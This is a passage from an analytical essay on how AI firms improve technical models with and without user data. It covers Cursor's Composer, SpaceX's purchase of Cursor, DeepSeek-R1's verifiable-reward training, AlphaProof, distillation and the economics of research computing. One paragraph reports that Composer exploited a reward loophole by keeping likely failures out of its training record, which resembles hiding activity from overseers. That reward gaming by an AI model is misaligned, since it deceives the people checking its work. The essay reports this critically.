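| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 56.9 | 65.9 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 61.7 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models at the time, and scored 25 points higher than its base model on CursorBench. The report attributes the gain to the extra pre-training and the simulated reinforcement learning. Cursor has not published a comparison of Composer 2 with and without training on live reactions, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much that training added. But it would have to help far more than the Composer 1.5 test suggests to account for much of this gain.

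CursorBench probably overstates Composer's ability, because Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' sessions, some of them on its own code, and trained Composer to work inside its own product. Composer's gains over Kimi K2.5 are smaller on the public tests, and on SWE-bench Multilingual they almost disappear if K2.5 is given the 73.0% score that its developer reports.

Computing power also mattered a great deal. Cursor ran an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, with three amounts of extra pre-training followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better the model predicted code after the extra pre-training, the more reward it later earned. In an April 2026 post on its partnership with SpaceX, Cursor says it scaled up reinforcement learning by over 20 times for Composer 1.5, and that each increase in computing power had produced a noticeably better model.

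Users probably helped less directly. Cursor chose its training tasks to match the most common uses of its product, and the report names this close match as one of its main lessons. A firm needs some users to learn what they ask for, but it doesn't need millions. CursorBench came from the sessions of Cursor's own staff, and it shows how much real requests differ from public tests. Its median task requires 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, but its median description is 390 characters, compared with at least 1,185 in those versions. An engineering firm could build a similar test from its own work.

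### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

On April 21, 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It exercised the option on June 16 and paid entirely in shares, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a notice from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. PitchBook calculated in *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) that the price was 30 times Cursor's annual revenue run rate of $2 billion.

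The two firms gave different reasons, and Cursor's was computing power. In an April post, it said it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train on xAI's Colossus data centres. When the purchase closed in August, Cursor (2026) again cited access to SpaceX's chips, which it called the largest fleet in the world, and did not mention user data.

SpaceX's first announcement, reproduced by Pulse 2.0 (2026), mentioned Cursor's product and its distribution to expert software engineers, alongside SpaceX's own computing power. SpaceX makes the case for data in a document for investors, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1. It says that programmers' use of Cursor generates "valuable developer interaction data", such as their prompts, successive changes and decisions about how to structure software. SpaceX expects these data to improve its models, including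 Grok, its general assistant. It also expects Cursor to bring its models to more programmers and create steady demand for them.

Data was therefore one of SpaceX's stated reasons, but we can't infer from the price how much SpaceX valued the data, because the price also covered customers, staff and a product. SpaceX clearly did not lack computing power, since the same filing describes a contract under which Anthropic, one of its main rivals, rents about 325,000 of SpaceX's chips for $1.25 billion a month.

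The purchase is also some evidence that other kinds of user data don't replace data from programmers. In its filing, SpaceX presents Grok's access to about 350 million posts a day on X, Musk's social network, as a key advantage. Yet Grok had lagged behind its rivals, especially at writing code, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* (2026). Grok may have lagged for many reasons. But SpaceX already had a general assistant, a social network and large data centres, and it still thought programmers' data was worth paying for. That would be strange if its other data had served the same purpose.

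### What Cursor's data added to Grok 4.5

SpaceX benefited from Cursor's data before it owned the company. The two firms trained Grok 4.5 together and released it on July 8, five weeks before the acquisition closed. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", from which the model learned how developers work and how agents interact with software. The Next Web reports that Musk had already credited "a lot" of Cursor data with improving newer versions of Grok.

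Neither firm has published a comparison with a model trained without the data. Cursor says it also added science and engineering tasks, research papers and other professional work to the training. Its engineers specified hard problems and how to verify the solutions, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the training environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The project also had SpaceX's computing power. Any of these could explain a large part of the improvement. For a later version, Grok 4.7, Cursor emphasises a larger base model and a longer training run on harder tasks.

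Grok 4.5's quality is also somewhat uncertain. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceX's chart showed the model ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several tests, but that SpaceX didn't claim it beat rivals' largest and newest models. Cursor left CursorBench out of the results because it had accidentally included an earlier copy of its own code in the training data. A data loop can easily cause this kind of error because the firm collects its training data and its tests from the same place.

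Grok 4.5 also shows how a specialist can expand beyond its specialty. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 for coding alone, then deliberately broadened the data for Grok 4.5, which it advertises for finance and legal work as well as software. Cursor still offers Composer 2.5 and doesn't claim that the broader data improved the coding. But once it had the computing power, it went beyond technical work within a few months of starting the partnership. A firm limited to technical work would have to turn down that extra business.

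### Whether a restricted firm could use programmers' feedback

A firm limited to technical work could run a feedback loop like Cursor's without offering a general assistant. It could sell a coding tool, or a design tool for mechanical engineers, and train on what its customers accept and delete. Cursor had about a million daily users when SpaceX announced the option, according to PitchBook, so the firm wouldn't need as many users as ChatGPT has.

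This feedback teaches a model about people, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. Jackson and colleagues write that the user is the hardest part of a programming session to simulate, and that models built to imitate users introduce their own errors. If simulations already reproduce the computer's behavior well, much of what live reactions add must be knowledge of the user.

Tab predicts what a programmer will do next, and Jain presumes that it forms some internal estimate of whether she will accept a suggestion. Tab is clearly a human model by Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, although a very narrow one. Learning that programmers reject half-finished function calls is far from learning how to flatter them. Composer comes closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, since it learns from how people respond to whole pieces of work. Cursor also tests how well Composer interprets ambiguous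 requests and copes with interruptions.

Their argument about checking applies here too. If a firm trains an agent to make edits that engineers keep, engineers' decisions to keep edits are no longer good evidence that the edits are right. The firm can still check software with tests it didn't use in training. Such tests are slow and expensive for a bracket that has to last twenty years, so the firm would lose more there by training on engineers' approval.

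Composer's tricks aren't strong evidence of this danger. It learned to keep likely failures out of its training record, which resembles a system hiding its activity from its overseers, but this required only a loophole in the reward, not an understanding of people. Simulated training also produced bad habits. For example, Composer 2 began writing long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

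Under Hubinger's STEM AI proposal, a firm could not train its model on programmers' reactions, because the model may train only on abstract technical problems. A firm with a looser rule could keep part of the benefit by having its engineers turn complaints into test problems. If a customer reports that a function crashes on an empty list, an engineer writes a test with an empty list, and the model trains on the result without seeing the complaint. The choice of problems would still reflect what customers care about, but it would reveal much less about them than their reactions do.

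The firm could also put what it learns about people in a separate small model, as Copilot did. A filter with 11 inputs can learn when programmers want a suggestion, and an engineer can see how much weight it gives each input. Jain calls this approach viable. Cursor preferred to train Tab directly because Tab already had a much richer representation of the code. A restricted firm might accept a somewhat worse product so that its main model never trains on anyone's approval.

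Neither method would teach the main model to interpret vague requests, and Cursor's own tasks suggest that most real requests are vague. The firm could ask its customers for fuller specifications, as engineering contracts often require, and train its model on those. The engineer with the cracking bracket would then have to state the load before she got an answer. A rival's assistant that guessed what she had left out would save her that work, even if it were no better at designing brackets.

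## Improving technical models without a public

A fully specified technical problem, such as a bracket design question that states the load, is easier for a model to answer and for a firm to use in training. The firm can often verify the answer and reward the model accordingly. It doesn't need customers to get such problems. It can take them from old examinations, pay experts to write them, generate them with other models, or collect them from its own staff.

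### One training step with a checkable answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese firm DeepSeek trained a model on problems like these. One problem in its data defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of

√(1² + a₁²) + √(3² + a₂²) + … + √((2n − 1)² + aₙ²),

where a₁ to aₙ are positive numbers that add up to 17. It asks for the only n that makes Sₙ a whole number.

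Each square root is the length of a sloping line that goes aₖ across and 2k − 1 up. Laid end to end, the lines go 17 across and 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² up. The path is shortest when it is straight, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If this is a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factors that work are 1 and 289, which give n² = 144 and n = 12.

The program that scores the model only compares the model's final number with 12. It gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

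In each training step, the model answers 32 questions 16 times each. The algorithm then compares the 16 answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, much as Cursor's formula for Tab does with its reward. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

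If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing because no answer is better than another. The useful questions are therefore the ones it sometimes gets right. Ordinary chat logs are probably a poor source of these. A good model answers many everyday requests correctly every time, and for harder ones the log rarely contains the right answer, because the user was asking for it.

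### What DeepSeek got from checks alone

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 80,000 technical questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero directly from a pre-trained base model, with no human examples of how to reason. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps.

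R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, for the public. The company started again from the base model and added training examples of readable reasoning, ordinary writing and question answering. In the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it also used a reward model for helpfulness.

| Score (%) | R1-Zero | R1 before its final reinforcement learning | Finished R1 |
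| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 43.2 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider (editing code) | 12.2 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
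| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already about as good as the finished R1 at mathematics and better at science, but it was far worse at chat and at following instructions. This is the clearest measurement I know of the difference between a technical gap and a human-facing one. On these tests, a developer with no user signals would have lagged only on human-facing tasks. Programming falls in between. R1-Zero did badly at editing code, and its successors improved after DeepSeek added examples of software engineering.

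DeepSeek also closed most of the gap in human-facing performance without asking users to judge answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in 66,000 pairs, and DeepSeek trained the reward model on those choices. Some of the questions came from users who had agreed to share them, and the rest came from public collections. The gain on Arena-Hard is probably inflated, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs with that test's own instructions. But R1 also did well with human voters, sharing first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025 after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

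The reinforcement learning and the extra examples took 147,000 hours of chip time, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This figure excludes the base model, staff and preliminary experiments, but it is a tiny part of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system now costs to develop.

The method has limits for technical work. DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them, and it did little large-scale training on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Multiple-choice science questions are easy to check, but a model that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time, regardless of its reasoning. When DeepSeek trained for longer with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at competitive programming. Meta found the same fault in version 12 of its characters.

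### Proofs that a computer verifies

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in one such language, Lean. Each step of a proof is a command, and Lean keeps track of what remains to be proved. A small core program verifies the finished proof.

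AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every step, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts. A proof with parts of 3 and 7 steps scores −7 rather than −10, which encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

There were far too few problems in Lean to train on, so Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations didn't match the original problem. Synthetic data usually passes on the mistakes of the model that wrote it, but these mistakes did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem was still a valid one for AlphaProof to prove or disprove, and Lean could check either result.

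The same property is a weakness in use. Lean guarantees that the proof fits the statement, but not that the statement is what the person meant. Human experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. An engineer who checks a design against a formal specification faces the same difficulty. If she leaves vibration out of the specification, a bracket that will break from vibration can still pass the check.

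AlphaProof solved three of the five Olympiad problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days, during which AlphaProof trained on variations of the problem. It solved neither of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. With a separate system for the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Mathematics systems have improved a great deal since then, so AlphaProof's failures are a poor guide to AI's current limits.

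AlphaProof used computing power instead of user data. Its main training took about 80,000 chip-days (4,000 chips for 20 days), which Hubert and colleagues think is beyond most academic groups. It solved 33% of a collection of past Olympiad problems with two minutes on one chip per problem, and 58% with 500 chip-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computing. A restricted firm could therefore replace user data in mathematics, but it would need the money for chips.

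### What paid experts supply

An expert who writes a problem can also write the answer, choose the difficulty and mark the step where a solution goes wrong. User logs usually contain none of these.

Writing the problems is expensive but affordable. Suppose a chemist charges $100 an hour and needs an hour to write one problem with a checked answer (both figures are invented). A set as large as DeepSeek's 80,000 questions would then cost $8 million, which is much more than DeepSeek paid for the chip time but still a small share of the cost of a leading model.

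Firms can also use models to turn a small amount of expert work into a lot of training data. DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, used a model to rewrite more in that style, and had people check the results. It eventually assembled about 800,000 training examples, mostly from its own models' answers, using around $10,000 of chip time.

Training environments, in which a model can use tools as well as answer questions, are harder to make because each one needs a reliable way to check the model's work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish their tests. It had a model write programs to generate candidate tests, dropped the tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. This worked because competitors had already submitted plenty of right and wrong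 solutions. Most branches of engineering have no such collection of labelled failures, so a firm would have to pay people to produce them or buy environments from someone who had done so.

A restricted firm's rivals can buy the same data it does, so paid data keeps it level with them without giving it a lead. Problems that experts are paid to write are also tidier than real ones, because an expert who knows that a program will grade the answer states everything the program needs. Cursor's engineers don't do this in their everyday requests.

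### Learning from a stronger model

A firm can also train its model to imitate a better one, which researchers call distillation. DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to distill its own model into six open models from Alibaba and Meta, which had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the six models then reasoned better than the versions Alibaba and Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

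If a firm can check answers, it can train a student model on better work than the teacher model usually produces. DeepSeek asked its model for several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. If a teacher solves a problem in 3 of 16 attempts, its student trains only on those 3.

Imitation works much less well if the teacher model's owner hides its reasoning. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's set averaged about 6,100 tokens, and nearly all of the one about Sₙ is working, so a student model that saw only the answer, "12", would learn very little. Imitation also limits how far the student can improve. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human examples because it suspected that copying people's reasoning would keep a model from finding better methods, and copying another model's reasoning could do the same. The student can surpass its teacher only through further training,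 for example on verifiable rewards.

The legal limits are mostly contractual. Leading developers' terms generally forbid customers from training competing models on the answers they buy, and a firm that has publicly accepted one restriction would find it hard to justify breaking another. But the line between using and not using rivals' answers is unclear. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's answers in its base model's pre-training data, but it found many of them on the web pages it had collected, and any firm that pre-trains on the web now learns a little from its rivals' models in the same way.

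Open-weight models offer a clearer way to improve technical models when their licences allow it. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The research institute Epoch AI lists the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted and those of Google's Gemma 4 as open for restricted use.

A restricted firm that trained on R1's reasoning would also copy the kind of knowledge about people that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. DeepSeek designed that reasoning to begin by working out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. DeepSeek had R1 reason in the first person because users find that more engaging, and it acknowledges that this may lead to unwarranted trust. R1-Zero would be a better teacher, although it too started from a model pre-trained on web pages and books.

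### A laboratory's own staff as users

An AI firm's staff use its models all day, know a lot about the work and find out fairly soon whether an answer was right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures on such use. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

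The figures on research are more informative. At each release, Anthropic asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more meaningful than the 52-fold figure itself. The goal and scoring method are also fixed in advance, so this is another task that can be checked automatically.

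To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn in their sessions. It showed models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

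Anthropic used these sessions as a test and doesn't report training on them, but they show why staff are useful users. A session with a researcher records mistakes, corrections and the final result, while a conversation with a member of the public usually ends long before anyone knows the result. A restricted firm could collect the same kind of records from its own chemists and engineers, but it would need enough staff to cover the fields it works in.

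Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these numbers, and some rely on Claude's judgment. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research doubted an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. The 80% figure is more recent and counts only merged code. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

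Anthropic's experience suggests that a good model speeds up the work of building the next one, which doesn't require a public. A restricted firm would get the same benefit, provided its own models were good at programming or its rules let it buy access to a rival's. But Anthropic also has millions of customers, so its experience doesn't show that staff alone are enough.

### How long a lead from user data could last

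If private user data gave the leading firms a large and lasting technical advantage, developers without that data should have trouble catching up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capability index, which combines the results of many tests. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

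Kimi K2.6, a typical case, scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later. Epoch's margins of error for these scores are around 10 points wide, so the lag between any single pair of models is uncertain.

However much private data contributed to a closed model's lead, anyone could therefore download a roughly equal open model within a few months. A restricted firm could start from the best open model and improve it with specialised training, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Its technical models would be unlikely to fall much more than four months behind, as long as someone keeps publishing strong open models. They would also inherit what the open model had learned about people.

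But the lag has not been shrinking. Although others match an individual advance within a few months, the leaders could remain a few months ahead indefinitely.

The length of the lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each new open model's lag from the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind by this measure, because it matched GPT-5.4 at 51 points on a different index. The best closed model in the same data, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The method measures the lag only on the day an open model comes out, so it leaves out the months when closed models improve and no new open model appears.

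Some fields have longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of six to seven months for computer security and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. Neither has much to do with conversation, so chat data probably doesn't explain the extra delay.

Epoch's estimate can't isolate the effect of user data. The closed firms have more computing power, which alone might explain a four-month lag. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, also have chat users. And if open-weight developers train on closed models' answers, they get part of whatever the closed firms learned from their users, so the lag could be short even if user data were valuable.

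According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, developers of open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it did not fully catch up. One explanation is that reasoning models depend heavily on verifiable rewards, which a rival can train on without any of OpenAI's data. The newer developers also had more money and experience by then, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

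People's votes also show a gap in chat. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual index of AI progress, reports that in March 2026 the top closed model led the top open one by 3.3% in Chatbot Arena's ratings, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and DeepSeek's 1,424. By the chess formula on which such ratings are based, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time, so DeepSeek's deficit in dealing with people is real but modest.

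### Where the substitutes run out

Slow checks are the biggest problem in training models for science and engineering. R1-Zero produced 512 answers in each of its 10,400 training steps, so a program had to mark about 5.3 million answers. If each answer were a new alloy that someone had to make and test, a thousand automated rigs running one test a day would need nearly 15 years. Simulations are faster, but a model trained on one will exploit its errors, much as Composer exploited the flaws in its reward. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests connecting models to real chemical and biological reagents, which would make the checks more reliable but no quicker. Public chat users don't run such tests, so the firm needs laboratories, as do its rivals.

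Choosing which problem to work on matters a great deal in research, and it cannot be checked automatically either. Anthropic says its staff still choose problems better than Claude, and Hubert and colleagues leave open how an AI could learn which mathematics is interesting. But the people who could teach this skill are experienced scientists, and a firm can employ them.

A large public helps most with judging what a person would enjoy, find moving or be persuaded by. DeepSeek found writing hard to reward with rules and used human examples for tasks without a reliable score. A firm limited to technical work can mostly do without this skill, since a proof or a circuit doesn't have to appeal to people's tastes.

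Vague requests are common in engineering, and the substitutes handle them badly. R1's large gain on IF-Eval shows that it learned to follow written instructions, which is different from guessing unstated ones. The engineer with the cracking bracket needs a longer conversation, but nearly all of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were a single question and answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may make R1 weaker in longer conversations.

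Real logs contain many of these exchanges, which gives a firm with a general assistant an advantage, although most of its users ask about things other than engineering. A restricted firm with a few hundred engineering clients might see more conversations about loads and tolerances than a general assistant does, if the clients agreed to share them.

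## From usage revenue to computing power

A firm can replace much of what users supply by paying for experts, test laboratories and chips. How much it loses by being limited to technical work therefore depends partly on how much research its income from usage would have funded. A firm with users spends some of that income on running the model for them, and uses part of the rest, together with money from investors, to buy computing power for research.

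### Research computing as an equation

The computing power a firm can put into research over some period is

C = (R − S + K) × a / p.

In a given period, R is the firm's revenue, S is the cost of serving users, and K is the outside capital the firm spends. The firm puts a share a of this money into computing power for research, at a price p per chip-hour. The rest pays for staff, marketing, reseller fees and everything else.

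Anthropic revealed most of these numbers in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving customers. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of computing power went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.69 billion, which can stand in for K. The bracket comes to $14.6 billion, and a is about 41%.

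Anthropic doesn't publish what it pays per chip. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI treats as the usual price of an Nvidia H100 in 2024, $5.93 billion would buy about 3 billion chip-hours, enough to run roughly 680,000 H100s for the whole six months.

### When a dollar of revenue brings in more than another dollar

Anthropic spent about 36 cents on research computing for every dollar of revenue in that half-year. Assume it would spend an extra dollar in the same way. Let h be that 36 cents and v the revenue that one more dollar of research computing eventually brings in. An extra dollar of revenue then leads to g = h × v dollars of further revenue, which lead to g² dollars, and so on. The total is 1 + g + g² + …

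If g is less than 1, the rounds shrink and the total settles at 1/(1 − g). If g is more than 1, each round is larger than the last and the loop compounds. At Anthropic's 36 cents, that requires a dollar of research computing to eventually bring in more than about $2.75.

The loop depends heavily on how long an improvement stays ahead of rivals. Suppose a dollar of research brings in $6 a year (an invented figure) until rivals catch up, and nothing afterwards. If they need four months, v is 2, g is 0.73 and the original dollar turns into about $3.70. If they need six months, v is 3, g is 1.09 and the loop compounds. The break-even point is about five and a half months. That is not far from the lag Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models, which was four months. In practice, revenue would fall less suddenly, since some customers stay after a rival catches up.

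A loop with a g of 0.73 nearly quadruples any income advantage that a firm has for other reasons, though the advantage doesn't grow without limit.

If a firm pays for research out of its own revenue R and spends hR on research computing, 1% more of that computing costs 0.01hR. If revenue rises by e% as a result, the firm gains 0.01eR, so v = e/h and g = e. The loop therefore compounds only as long as 1% more research computing eventually brings in more than 1% more revenue.

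Outside capital temporarily lowers the revenue that each dollar of research must bring in. If investors added 50 cents for every extra dollar of revenue (also an invented figure), and Anthropic spent it in the same proportions as the rest, research would get 57 cents instead of 36, and a dollar of research would have to bring in only $1.76. But investors expect their money back with a profit, so a loop that needs their money every round runs faster but can't sustain itself.

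### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's accounts come from its filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI is still private, and most of the figures about it come from unnamed people who know what it told investors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $17.0 billion (company filing) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $0.6 billion (company filing) |
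| Annualised revenue | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) | $67.8 billion (third quarter multiplied by four) |
| Share from business customers | More than half (company president) | About 85% (investment firm) |
| Money in hand | More than $130 billion, end of September (company) | $131.7 billion, end of June (company filing) |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* is the source for OpenAI's quarterly revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) is the source for its loss. The annualised figure comes from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI calculates this figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. An earlier figure of about $70 billion was widely quoted.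 *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes the reduction to $50 billion partly to different accounting.

Anthropic's quarterly figures are in an amendment to its filing, which Rijo (2026) examines in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The table uses quarterly figures because the company left its latest run rate blank.

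The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the first half of 2026, all of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs were about a fifth of its revenue. Subtracting a fifth from its third-quarter revenue leaves $13.6 billion, so Anthropic was probably still well ahead of OpenAI.

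### What more computing power has returned

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research computing grew about fivefold and its revenue fourteenfold. If the computing had caused all of that revenue growth, the loop would easily have been compounding. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue was already above $20 billion at the end of 2025, and it has grown by at most two and a half times. That is less than the increase in its committed computing spending, so by the same crude test OpenAI's loop falls short of compounding.

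Neither comparison isolates the effect of computing power. Companies were adopting AI quickly anyway, developers found cheaper ways to train, and some of the chips OpenAI paid for in 2026 will not produce models until 2027. Comparing the two firms gives stronger evidence. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet Anthropic earned more in 2026. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, credits this partly to Anthropic's popular coding tool. A firm's choice of products seems to have mattered at least as much as how many chips it had, which is encouraging for a firm that can sell only technical products.

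Better models do seem to raise revenue quickly. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stayed flat through October and November, largely because its latest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed customers. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals', though he also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. OpenAI cut its prices in the same period, so customers weren't responding to quality alone.

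Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the amount they use, and a programmer who finds a better model can send the next request to it. In search, by contrast, Allcott and colleagues found that people barely reacted to worse results. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers can also grow quickly. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers it had a year earlier now pay about nine times as much.

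Customers' reactions to relative quality drive the loop but also limit it. Part of the revenue a firm gains from a better model comes from its rivals' sales, and the rivals can win it back. If every firm doubles its research, much of the gain cancels out, so v is smaller for the industry than it appears to any one firm.

Rivals can also catch up for less than the leader spent. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of that went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A competitor can learn from the finished models which methods worked and skip many of the failed experiments.

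### How much of the research users pay for

Money from customers and investors goes into the same account, so separating the two requires a convention. The natural one is to assume that revenue first pays for serving the customers who supplied it. What remains, before any other costs, is the most that users could have contributed to research.

| $ billion | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
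| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.7 | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Cost of serving | 1.8 | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Left over | 1.9 | 0.14 | 13.91 |
| Computing power for research | 5.0 | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Most that users could have paid | 38% | 12% | All of it |

The OpenAI column is a rough estimate by Epoch AI, based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. Those documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion. The estimate also leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

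Investors therefore paid for most of OpenAI's research in 2024, and they still fund much of the company. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Revenue covered 38% of costs that year and about 48% in the third quarter of 2026. If research made up 60% of the third quarter's costs (an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't published the split) and revenue paid for everything else first, users paid for only about $1.6 billion of the $12.5 billion spent on research.

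Revenue growth hasn't yet reduced the amount OpenAI needs from investors. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and its costs by about $4.1 billion, so its loss grew in dollars even though it shrank as a share of revenue.

Anthropic went from depending on investors to funding itself almost entirely from revenue in about a year. In the first half of 2026, revenue covered all its research computing and nearly all its other costs. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion in six years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

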